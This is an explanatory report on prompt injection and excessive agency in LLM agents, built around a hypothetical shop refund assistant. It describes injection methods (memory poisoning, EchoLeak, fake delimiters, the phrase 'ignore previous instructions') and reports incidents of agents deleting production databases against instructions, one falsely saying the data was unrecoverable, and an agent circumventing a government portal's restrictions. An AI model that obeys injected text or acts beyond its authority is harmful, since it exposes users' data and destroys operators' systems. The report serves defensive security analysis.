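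Injected instructions are easy to overlook in tool descriptions. If the shop installed `search_policy` from an outside supplier, the supplier wrote the description in its schema and could have included a sentence about when to issue refunds. The model would process that sentence with every e-mail, even those unrelated to the search tool. The supplier could also change the description in an update, months after the shop's developer had reviewed it.

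Respan notes that an injection that writes to long-term memory affects every later session that loads that memory. Suppose a customer's e-mail in March says that the shop has approved all her future refunds in advance. The model refuses her request that day, but its summary of the case says that she has advance approval. When she writes again in June, the model's context includes the summary but not the original e-mail. The claim is now in the model's own words, in a record that the shop's software created, so neither the model nor a support worker can easily tell that it came from her. A developer who tests the assistant one e-mail at a time would miss this problem, because the injection seems to fail on the first e-mail.

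### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can use a company's e-mails and documents to answer employees' questions. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how an outsider could steal data remotely, without logging in, by sending a single e-mail. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that it worked without the recipient opening a link or doing anything else.

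An attacker could have extracted any data in Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Because Copilot uses RAG, the data at risk depended on what it had retrieved for the user's question. In an office, that might be a contract or a colleague's salary.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. In the basic attack, injected instructions make the model find private data and put it in the address of a link. The data goes to the attacker's server when the user clicks the link, but EchoLeak worked without a click. Reddy and Gujral report that it also got past two of Microsoft's defences against this kind of attack, a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and software that removed links from Copilot's answers.

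Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything (Information Security Buzz describes the fix as "server-side"). GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has a dash in place of the affected version number. Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, about five months after it first contacted Microsoft.

The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that there was no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that an indirect injection could defeat the defences of a widely used product, though it is not a known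 case of data theft.

EchoLeak is also a real example of the labelling problem in incident counts. Microsoft used the phrase "AI command injection" in its advisory, but Information Security Buzz reports that the company classified the problem as information disclosure.

The fix did not remove the conditions that made the attack possible. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that reads e-mail and searches company files will usually have the first two. The refund assistant has all three because it can look up any order, processes e-mail from strangers and can send e-mail to any address.

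### Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model disregard the safety rules it learned in training and, for example, explain how to make a weapon. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 definition closely linked prompt injection to jailbreaking. The 2025 edition distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection and called jailbreaking one form of prompt injection. In the 2026 edition, according to Respan, jailbreaking is a subset of direct injection.

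Willison considers jailbreaking a different problem, which is consistent with his definition. Someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon may be using the model with no application around it, and so no developer's prompt for the untrusted text to join. The two problems also harm different people. A jailbreaker gets the answer he wanted, against the wishes of the company that made the model. In the kettle example, the users are the support team, and they did not want the refunds.

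OWASP has some reason to group jailbreaking with prompt injection, since both work because text in the context can outweigh what the model learned in training. They can also occur together, as when text on a web page makes a model drop its safety rules while summarising the page for someone else. The 2026 edition puts jailbreaking under direct injection, where this case does not fit easily.

OWASP's advice treats prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. The 2025 edition says that developers can help mitigate prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and in how the application handles input, while preventing jailbreaks takes "ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms." Developers who build on another company's model have to rely on that company for those updates.

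Willison's distinction is also more useful for testing. Issuing a refund breaks no safety rule, so a model that refuses every request for weapons or malware might still refund five orders because of a hidden line in an e-mail. A supplier could pass thousands of jailbreak tests and truthfully report that it had tested for prompt injection in OWASP's sense, but the shop would still not know whether a customer's e-mail could trigger a refund. A buyer should ask whether the tests placed instructions in e-mails, documents and tool results, and whether they checked which tools the model then called.

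### Instructions that the user wants followed

The refund assistant can't treat all outside text as data and ignore any instructions in it, because its job is to act on customers' requests. "Please refund the kettle" is an instruction from an untrusted source, and the developer wants the model to follow it.

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to install a program by following the supplier's setup guide, which involves downloading a package, creating a settings file and restarting the server. The agent takes instructions from a document that a stranger wrote, but the employee asked it to, and its developer built it for tasks like this, so there is no injection under OWASP's definition. There is none under the narrow definition either, because that definition describes an attack. The agent still joins untrusted content to a trusted prompt, so it is as vulnerable as it would be if the guide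 were hostile.

Now suppose step 7 of the guide is to send the server's password file to the supplier. If the agent does so, that is prompt injection under either definition. Step 7 could be written with the same grammar and polite tone as the six steps before it. It differs from them because the employee's request did not cover it, and the agent cannot learn that from the guide alone.

Other steps are less clear. Turning off the firewall, for example, might be necessary for the installation, careless advice, or preparation for an attack. She might agree to it if the agent asked her. Neither she nor the developer had thought about firewalls, so a definition based on what someone intended doesn't settle whether the step counts as prompt injection.

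OWASP gives a similar example. A company puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about it uses an LLM to improve his résumé for the job, and the company detects it. OWASP calls this unintentional injection, which is true of the applicant, although the company planted the instruction on purpose. If the job description had also asked applicants to put a reference number at the top, he would have wanted the model to follow that instruction. Both instructions would come from the same author in the same document, and would differ only in whether they serve the applicant's purpose.

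Injected text can be a false statement rather than an instruction. If a customer falsely claims that her kettle arrived cracked, the assistant refunds it, as the developer intended for cracked kettles. This is ordinary fraud, and it could fool a human employee too. But if she falsely claims that a manager has approved refunds for her last five orders and the model accepts the claim, OWASP's definition of prompt injection applies, because the developer never meant for customers to be able to report a manager's approval.

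In each example, the model gives a text more authority than its author has. A customer is allowed to describe the state of her parcel and ask for her money back, but not to approve refunds or change the policy. The wording of her e-mail doesn't reliably separate what she is allowed to do from what she isn't, so a filter also needs information about who wrote the text and what the shop allows that person to decide.

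## Training and filtering against prompt injection

Four common methods can make a prompt injection less likely to succeed. The application can mark external text as untrusted. The model's developer can train it to rank instructions by source, or fine-tune it on examples of attacks. A classifier can also check the model's inputs or outputs. None of these methods can rule out a successful injection or limit the damage from one.

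### Marking untrusted text

The application can put untrusted text between delimiters that mark where it begins and ends. The refund assistant's code could wrap each e-mail in `<customer_email>` and `</customer_email>`, and the system prompt could explain that text between these tags comes from a customer and cannot change the refund rules. David C writes that even simple tags can help, and that Microsoft found several ways of marking data that make injection harder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft calls its technique spotlighting.

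But an attacker can write an e-mail that contains a closing tag followed by a sentence in the developer's style, which then appears to be outside the customer's text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts from a public competition and found that fake syntax and delimiters were among the most successful strategies against both GPT and Claude models. The shop's code could remove tags from incoming e-mail, or choose a random tag for each call so that a customer can't guess it.

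The code can also mark the whole e-mail by replacing every space with an unusual character, so every part carries the mark, wherever the attacker claims that the e-mail ends. It can go further and convert the e-mail to Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The system prompt then tells the model to decode the e-mail and treat the result as data. The encoded text looks nothing like the developer's instructions, but the model may decode it badly and misread an order number, or decode an instruction correctly and then follow it.

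### Training the model to resist

Developers teach a model to rank instructions by source by training it on conversations in which two sources conflict and rewarding it for following the higher-priority one. The system prompt usually outranks the user, and the user outranks text that arrives through a tool. The training must also include harmless requests from lower-ranked sources, or the model may learn to refuse them.

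This only works if the application labels its inputs correctly. The refund assistant starts a new run for each e-mail, and a developer might put that e-mail in the user's message because there is no other user text. The model would then give a stranger the authority of the support team. Passing the e-mail as a tool result would avoid this, but the label would still cover the whole e-mail, so the request to refund the kettle and the hidden line about five other orders would have the same authority.

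Fine-tuning on attacks can teach the model to distinguish such cases. As before, s is the developer's instructions and u is the untrusted text, here the kettle e-mail with its hidden line. Let y₁ be a request to refund the kettle and y₂ a request to refund all five orders. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise P(y₁ | s ⊕ u) relative to P(y₂ | s ⊕ u). With enough varied examples, the model also gets better at resisting attacks that were not in its training data, though nobody can check this for every possible attack.

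OpenAI generates such examples automatically. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company explains how it does this for the agent in its Atlas browser:

1. OpenAI trains an LLM to act as the attacker, using reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to success more probable.
2. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
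3. The simulator runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the draft, often several times, before choosing a final version.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent, giving priority to the attacks that still succeed.

In one attack found this way, an e-mail in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail and sent the resignation letter.

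Unlike outsiders, the attacker can use the agent's private reasoning to improve its drafts. This may help OpenAI find many attacks first, but outsiders can still try strategies the attacker never produced.

### Filters before and after the model

A classifier can inspect a document before the main model acts on it. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. Microsoft's Prompt Shields also filters inputs. A classifier can also inspect the model's proposed tool calls and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines probes with a classifier for tool calls.

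David C warns against deny-lists, which block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A trained classifier can recognise many rewordings, but it will also flag some legitimate text. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 e-mails a month, ten of which contain injections, and its filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other e-mails. It would flag nine attacks and about 100 legitimate e-mails. This may be acceptable if flagged messages go to an employee, but if the code deletes them, about 100 customers a month will get no answer.

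Anthropic argues that auto mode is strong because an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both layers miss the same attacks, as many as 10% could get through. An injection disguised as an ordinary refund request might get past both layers, because neither the e-mail nor the resulting tool call would look suspicious.

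### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the application completes correctly. Evaluating a defence requires both figures, because an assistant that never answers its e-mail has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Anthropic's injection results for its model Claude Opus 5 include how often attacks succeeded with auto mode on, but not how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions.

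The choice of denominator can change the success rate a lot. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers divided successes by attempts, which gave a rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

They also counted most attacks as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it in its final answer to the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, so its published rate is 8.5%. The 16% figure would be more relevant to the refund assistant, because it issues refunds without anyone watching and an attacker doesn't need it to hide what it did.

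An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger. A customer attacking the refund assistant would have to guess at its tools and system prompt. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. But the rates are averages over 464 participants of varying skill, and the best of them probably succeeded more often. The competition also excluded attacks that develop over several turns.

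Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the test matters:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the public competition | 0.5% |
| Replay of attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| One attempt with a "very strong" attack, in a Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's browser test with an adaptive attacker, without filters | 8.0% |

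The first two figures come from Dziemian and colleagues, the third from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last from Anthropic. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, also ran the competition. A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures to the shop.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

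1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If a model becomes ten times less likely to follow an injected instruction, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This is a serious obstacle for someone who writes each e-mail by hand, but much less of one for someone who uses a program to send them.

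Real attempts are not independent, and the formula often predicts too many successes. In the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts about 38% for ten and 99% for 100, given the 4.7% rate for one attempt.

The main reason is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only about 43% of scenarios, and more attempts can't raise that share above 50%. In general, if pᵢ is the success probability in scenario i, the share of scenarios with at least one success in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. This never exceeds the formula's result for the average p, because each extra attempt adds less in scenarios that are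 already easy.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 include an extreme example. In a test where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, 0.54% of attacks succeeded. The test had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, so about 15 attacks succeeded. All of them were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The formula would have predicted at least one success in about two-thirds of the scenarios.

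The formula can also predict too few successes, because attackers learn from failure. In the public competition, successes against several models rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found effective strategies and reused them. The same wording can also work on different targets. Attacks built on one template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If a thousand shops used the same refund assistant, an e-mail that worked on one of them would probably work on many others.

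But repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. The shop might notice if one customer sent a hundred strange e-mails about a kettle.

### From the 2025 competition to the 2026 models

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, covered agents that call tools but not those that write code or operate a computer. The first very large competition followed in 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Direct injections succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. When the researchers replayed a selection of the attacks against each model, most models failed nearly 100% of the time within ten attempts.

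Anthropic has since stopped reporting that benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for a similar reason.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Attack success correlated only weakly with scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The researchers conclude that training affects a model's resistance to attacks more than capability does.

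When successful attacks on each model were replayed on all the others, the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on other models, whereas none of those from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark consisting largely of attacks that worked on weak models can therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

Gray Swan has since built benchmarks from newer rounds of the competition. In Anthropic's tests with 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, the probability of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has results for a set of 1,810 attacks, which also includes some from April. On this set, the success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

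Comparisons within each set are more reliable than comparisons between the two, and both sets show a reduction of about two-thirds from one model to the next. The results do not show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable as Opus 5, because Sol's rate differs between the sets (20.0% against 27.0%), and OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without additional ones.

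OpenAI's internal test shows a larger improvement, with the success rate of indirect attacks falling from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. But these attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra, so the low rate may partly reflect Astra's exposure to similar attacks.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the report it published with the model in July 2026, has separate results for three kinds of work. The figures below are for models that generate reasoning before they act and have no additional safeguards. The figures in brackets are the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

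| Model | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Browser use, 10 attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

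Mythos 5 did well in coding and badly in a browser. The two tests involved different attacks as well as different tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of the task alone, but a buyer who saw only the coding result would badly misjudge the model's safety in a browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a similar gap. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against it failed in a constrained coding environment, while in a graphical interface 17.8% of single attempts succeeded and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

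Reasoning before acting had no consistent effect. It lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browser use.

Filters helped by very different amounts. Anthropic's probes reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding (about 70%), but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use (about 28%). With auto mode in the browser test, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, and no attack succeeded against the other three models. Better filters made a large difference in the earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, where an old set of safeguards lowered the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6% and an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

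Outsiders have checked some of these results, but not independently of the companies. Gray Swan ran the public competition with government institutes in the UK and the US, and showed participants anonymised model names. Several of the companies whose models it tested sponsored the competition, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper.

### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 post on Atlas that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that outside experts saw the risk as "a feature not a bug". David C shares this view, and OWASP's 2026 entry suggests the same. Seven months later, after Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited zero successful attacks in 129 browser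 scenarios.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they use "solved" differently. OpenAI and David C mean a guarantee that covers every possible input, as programmers have for SQL injection. No test can provide that, since nobody can try every text. The Decoder means that attacks almost never succeed, which is possible without a guarantee, since a model might fail only once in a million attempts.

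The main disagreement is over whether low attack success rates will last once attackers adapt to the new defences. The record of earlier defences gives reason for doubt, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat most published defences.

Anthropic cites this work and tries to test against adaptive attackers, but some of its tests do so only partly. In coding, the automated attacker was refined on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. The low success rate shows that attacks developed against older models rarely work on Opus 5, but it is weaker evidence about attacks developed against Opus 5 itself. The computer-use test is more adaptive because the attacker optimised its attacks directly against the test cases, but it has only 14 scenarios. Anthropic had also paid outsiders to attack earlier models in a live bug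 bounty, but the one for Opus 5 was not ready when the system card came out.

Even zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios leaves some uncertainty. If attacks worked in a share q of all browser scenarios, the probability of seeing none in 129 randomly chosen ones would be (1 − q)^129. This is about 5% when q is 2.3%, so the result is compatible with a true share of up to roughly 2%. The calculation also assumes random sampling, but Anthropic did not choose the scenarios at random from the attacks people will try in the future.

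Still, the improvement is large and appears in several different tests, so the defences are useful. If the refund assistant runs on Opus 4.8, these results are a good reason to switch to Opus 5, but the shop cannot tell from them how often its own assistant will fail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which are success rates in test environments rather than probabilities of a breach. The number of breaches also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and what they know about the application.

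The shop could get a better estimate by testing the assistant with its own tools and policies. Suppose it sends 300 different injected e-mails and none works. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the shop can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%. At 1%, an attacker who sent 100 e-mails would have about a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. A perfect test score would therefore not justify letting the assistant keep a payment key that works for every past order.

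## Excessive agency: too much functionality, permission or autonomy

When a model follows a hidden instruction, the damage depends on what the application lets it do. An assistant that only drafts replies for a shop employee might waste some of her time, while one with a payment key can give away the shop's money. OWASP uses "agency" for the ability to call functions and act on other systems, and almost every useful agent has some. In Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google describes the core problem as a scope of action that is "too broad and poorly controlled."

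OWASP's definition applies whatever made the model go wrong. The triggers listed in the 2025 edition include hallucination, a harmless but badly written prompt, a poorly performing model, direct or indirect injection, and a compromised tool or peer agent. The 2023 version of the entry, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM08*, has the same three root causes but does not mention peer agents.

Suppose the shop adds a second agent that inspects customers' photos and reports any damage to the refund assistant. If text hidden in a photo makes the second agent report a cracked lid on every kettle, the assistant will pay refunds even though its own model is working normally. The shop could lose the same money if the assistant misread an order number. A developer can limit the loss in both cases without knowing which is more likely.

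### The three root causes

Excessive functionality means that the tools can do things the task does not need. OWASP's first example is a developer who wants an agent to read documents and chooses an outside supplier's tool that can also change and delete them. In another, a developer tries out a tool, replaces it with a better one and forgets to remove the first, so the agent can still call it. The third is a tool that should run one particular shell command but fails to block others. (A shell runs typed commands and can do almost anything that the computer's user can.)

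A tool has excessive permissions when the credential it uses on another system allows more than the tool needs. For example, a tool that only needs to read a database might log in with an account that can also add, change and delete records. A tool that fetches the current user's files might use a privileged account that can access everyone's files.

Excessive autonomy means that an application takes high-impact actions without an independent check. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

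One way to see how the causes combine is to let F be the set of actions the tools can carry out, P the set the credentials allow, and H the set that must wait for a person's approval. The model can then cause these actions on its own:

A = (F ∩ P) \ H

These are the actions in both F and P but not in H. Agency is excessive when A contains any action outside N, the set of actions the task needs the model to take on its own.

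OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming e-mail. The task requires only reading, but the tool can also send messages, the login permits sending, and nobody reviews outgoing messages. A hostile e-mail could therefore make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The attack requires all three conditions, so the developer could stop it by using a tool that can only read, using a read-only login, or requiring the user to press "send".

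The formula leaves out permissions that no tool can use yet, although OWASP counts them as excessive. For instance, the refund assistant's mail token can delete messages, but `send_reply` cannot request a deletion. The unused permission does no harm until a developer adds a tool for tidying the mailbox. The assistant can then delete customers' complaints, even though nobody has granted it a new permission.

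### Removing one cause at a time

The refund assistant has all three problems: `send_reply` can write to any address (functionality), the payment key works for any past order (permission), and refunds go out without approval (autonomy). Each column of this table shows what happens if the shop fixes one of these and leaves the other two:

| What goes wrong | Replies can go only to the customer who wrote | Payment key works only for orders from the last 30 days | An employee must approve each refund |
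|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden line makes the assistant e-mail an order record to an outsider | Prevented | Still possible | Still possible |
| The assistant refunds a toaster from last spring | Still possible | Prevented | Prevented if the employee notices |
| The assistant mixes up two recent orders and refunds the wrong one | Still possible | Still possible | Prevented if the employee notices |

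No single change prevents all three mishaps. Requiring an employee's approval could stop two of them, but only if the employee pays attention. Someone who approves 200 refunds a day may stop reading them, and the assistant then has as much autonomy as before. OWASP's mail assistant could do without the ability to send mail, but the shop can't remove its assistant's refund function because paying refunds is part of the job.

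### The confused deputy

David C describes an LLM as a confused deputy, a term from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The folder also held the company's billing file, which ordinary users could not change. But users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

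The operating system let the compiler write to that file because the compiler had permission, without checking whether the user did. The compiler was using its own authority on the user's behalf, but the request to open the file didn't show that.

The refund assistant can make the same mistake without any hidden text. Suppose a customer asks for the delivery address on order 4502, which belongs to someone else. The model calls `look_up_order` and sends her the address. She has no access to the database, but the assistant's account can read every order, and the database cannot check who the request is for. The shared privileged account in OWASP's example creates this problem too.

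Removing unused permissions only partly solves the problem. An account that can read all orders has far more access than is needed to answer any one e-mail, even though the assistant may have to look up orders for hundreds of customers in a day. Someone reviewing the assistant's permissions would have to check whose orders it can read while answering a particular customer, as well as which orders it needs in general.

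Excessive agency also covers cases in which nobody is misusing the program's authority, such as the mix-up between two recent orders.

### Output handling and consumption

Improper output handling, which fell to tenth place in 2026, concerns how an application checks a model's output before passing it on. Suppose the code behind `look_up_order` pastes the order number from the model into an SQL query without checking it, so that a prompt injection in an e-mail can lead to an SQL injection. The missing check is improper output handling, while the database account's ability to change orders is an excessive permission. A read-only account would prevent the changes but could still leak data. Checking that the order number contains only digits would stop this attack altogether.

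That check does not catch a refund for the wrong order, because the request contains a real order number in the right format. Conversely, a chatbot with no tools has very little agency but can still leak data if the program that displays its answers automatically loads any link in them. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry on output handling now explicitly covers such programs.

The harm from unbounded consumption is the bill or the slowdown, regardless of what the individual actions do. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user's request can turn into hundreds of operations, either because of an attacker or because an agent is stuck in a loop. If the refund assistant searches the policy folder 400 times for one answer, each search is allowed and changes nothing, but the shop pays for the model calls. Refunding the wrong order, by contrast, does harm but costs almost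 nothing to compute. Excessive agency and unbounded consumption overlap when an agent can spend money on computing, for example by starting cloud servers.

OWASP first published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools, memory between sessions and consequences in other systems. The refund assistant has all of these, so its developer would need both lists. The 2026 entry on excessive agency refers readers to the agentic list for such cases.

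### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported on X that the agent deleted his production database, which held live data on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent also wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones.

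Nobody had attacked the agent. Lemkin's instruction was text in the agent's context, so it may have made a deletion less likely, but the agent could still delete the database. To make a freeze reliable, Replit would have had to use software outside the model to block changes.

A similar accident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the production database and its backups with a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It describes these events:

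1. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem. Nobody had told it to delete a database.
2. It found a Railway access token in storage on the user's machine.
3. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project, which could be limited further to one environment, such as the one for testing.
4. The agent used the token to request the deletion through Railway's programming interface, which carried it out immediately, with no way to undo it. On Railway's website, a user could have reversed the same action for 48 hours.

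All three root causes contributed. The agent could send any request to any web address, the token allowed far more than the work required, and the deletion took effect without confirmation. A limit on the number of requests would not have prevented the deletion, which took only one request.

Nobody had set up the token as a credential for one of the agent's tools, so a review of those tools would have missed it, even though it gave the agent its most dangerous ability. When an agent has a shell, P includes every credential the agent can find on the machine.

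Railway has an interest in defending its product, but Abdelwahab also admits faults in it, which makes his account more credible. He writes that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which scope to choose, and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Computing reported that Railway's system wiped the backups, but Abdelwahab writes that they only appeared unavailable and that the company recovered all the data.

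### How much agency is excessive?

The formula assumes that someone can list N, the actions the task needs. This is easy for an assistant that summarises e-mail but much harder for a coding agent. An agent that has to fix a failing test might need to install a package, restart a service or delete a corrupted folder, and nobody knows which until the work is under way. When an application needs to write files, OWASP recommends giving it a tool that can only do that, instead of a shell. That advice suits many applications, but a coding agent also has to run the code it writes.

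Almost no shell command is excessive if the agent's needs include everything that any future task might require. If they include only what the current task turns out to require, most of what a shell can do is excessive, but the developer can't tell which part until the task is finished.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) counts authority as excessive if the user did not grant it or the task does not need it. The first condition is useful when the second is hard to apply. If fixing the test turns out to require an administrator's password that nobody offered, using it is excessive even though the task needs it, and the agent should stop and ask. The deletion at PocketOS would be excessive under both conditions.

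The damage a mistaken command can do also depends on what the shell can reach. A command that might waste an hour of work in a temporary copy of the code, with no credentials or network connection, could shut down a business if run on a laptop that holds a production token. A developer may not know whether an agent needs every shell command, but she can usually find out which ones would do damage that is hard to reverse.

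OWASP's advice on autonomy in 2023 was that a person should approve all actions, but in 2025 it recommended approval only for high-impact ones. Someone still has to decide what counts as high-impact. For example, a hundred £38 refunds might count even though a single one probably doesn't.

Larry Maccherone argues that an agent with less freedom is less able to repair its own security gaps. This argument has some merit as an objection to taking away a coding agent's shell. It is a weaker reason to leave a production token where the agent can find it, because the agent did not need to be able to delete the customer's live data in order to fix an unrelated problem.

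An agent can also go beyond any authority its developer could have given it. During an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, denied the agent some of the information it requested, and the agent circumvented the restrictions and accessed non-public files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no individual private data. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified the government on September 10, and the prime minister disclosed it later that month. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend," in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government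 health portal* (2026).

The breach resembles excessive agency because a harmful action followed from unexpected model output, but its root cause is unclear. OpenAI had no authority over the portal, so it cannot have given the agent excessive permissions there. The agent did have broad functionality, and OWASP lists a tool that can fetch any web address among the open-ended tools to avoid. But nobody can list in advance every page an agent will need to research public statistics. Excessive autonomy seems the best fit, since no check outside the model stopped the agent after the portal had refused it access. This is only a guess, because public accounts do not describe OpenAI's checks.

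The portal's security was also part of the problem. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. An agent given only the access its task needs can still exceed its authority if another system fails to keep it out. P therefore has to include what other systems fail to prevent as well as what they permit, and a developer cannot list all of that in advance.

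### How often agents have or use too much access

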